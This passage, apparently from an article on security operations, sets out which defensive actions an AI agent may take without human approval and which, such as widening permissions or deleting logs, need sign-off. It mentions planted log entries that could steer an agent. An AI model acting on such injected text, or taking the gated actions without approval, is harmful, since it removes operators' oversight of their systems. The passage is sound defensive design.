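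| Install a vendor's patch for a flaw under attack | Usually | Staged rollout, a tested way back, and confirmation that the release is genuine |
| Quarantine a newly downloaded file | Yes | The product verifies the file at the moment it acts |
| Block an outside address | Yes | A whitelist, a limit on the number of blocks, and an expiry date |
| Restart one of several identical servers | Yes | A limit on repeated restarts |
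| Merge new code, or add a new package | No | |
| Widen a permission or disable a control | No | |
| Delete data or logs | No | |

This is stricter than some current automatic merging practices, but it lets the agent do most of the urgent work. It is also slightly more permissive than the agencies' examples, which include system resets among the actions that may need approval. A restart seems safe enough to exempt from approval if it affects one of 20 identical servers, but not if it affects the only database.

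Carrying out the actions marked "yes" does not require a language model. Czarniak advises limiting AI tools to recommending containment measures and having fixed, pre-tested procedures execute them. A planted log entry could still trigger the wrong procedure, but it couldn't make the agent create a new one.
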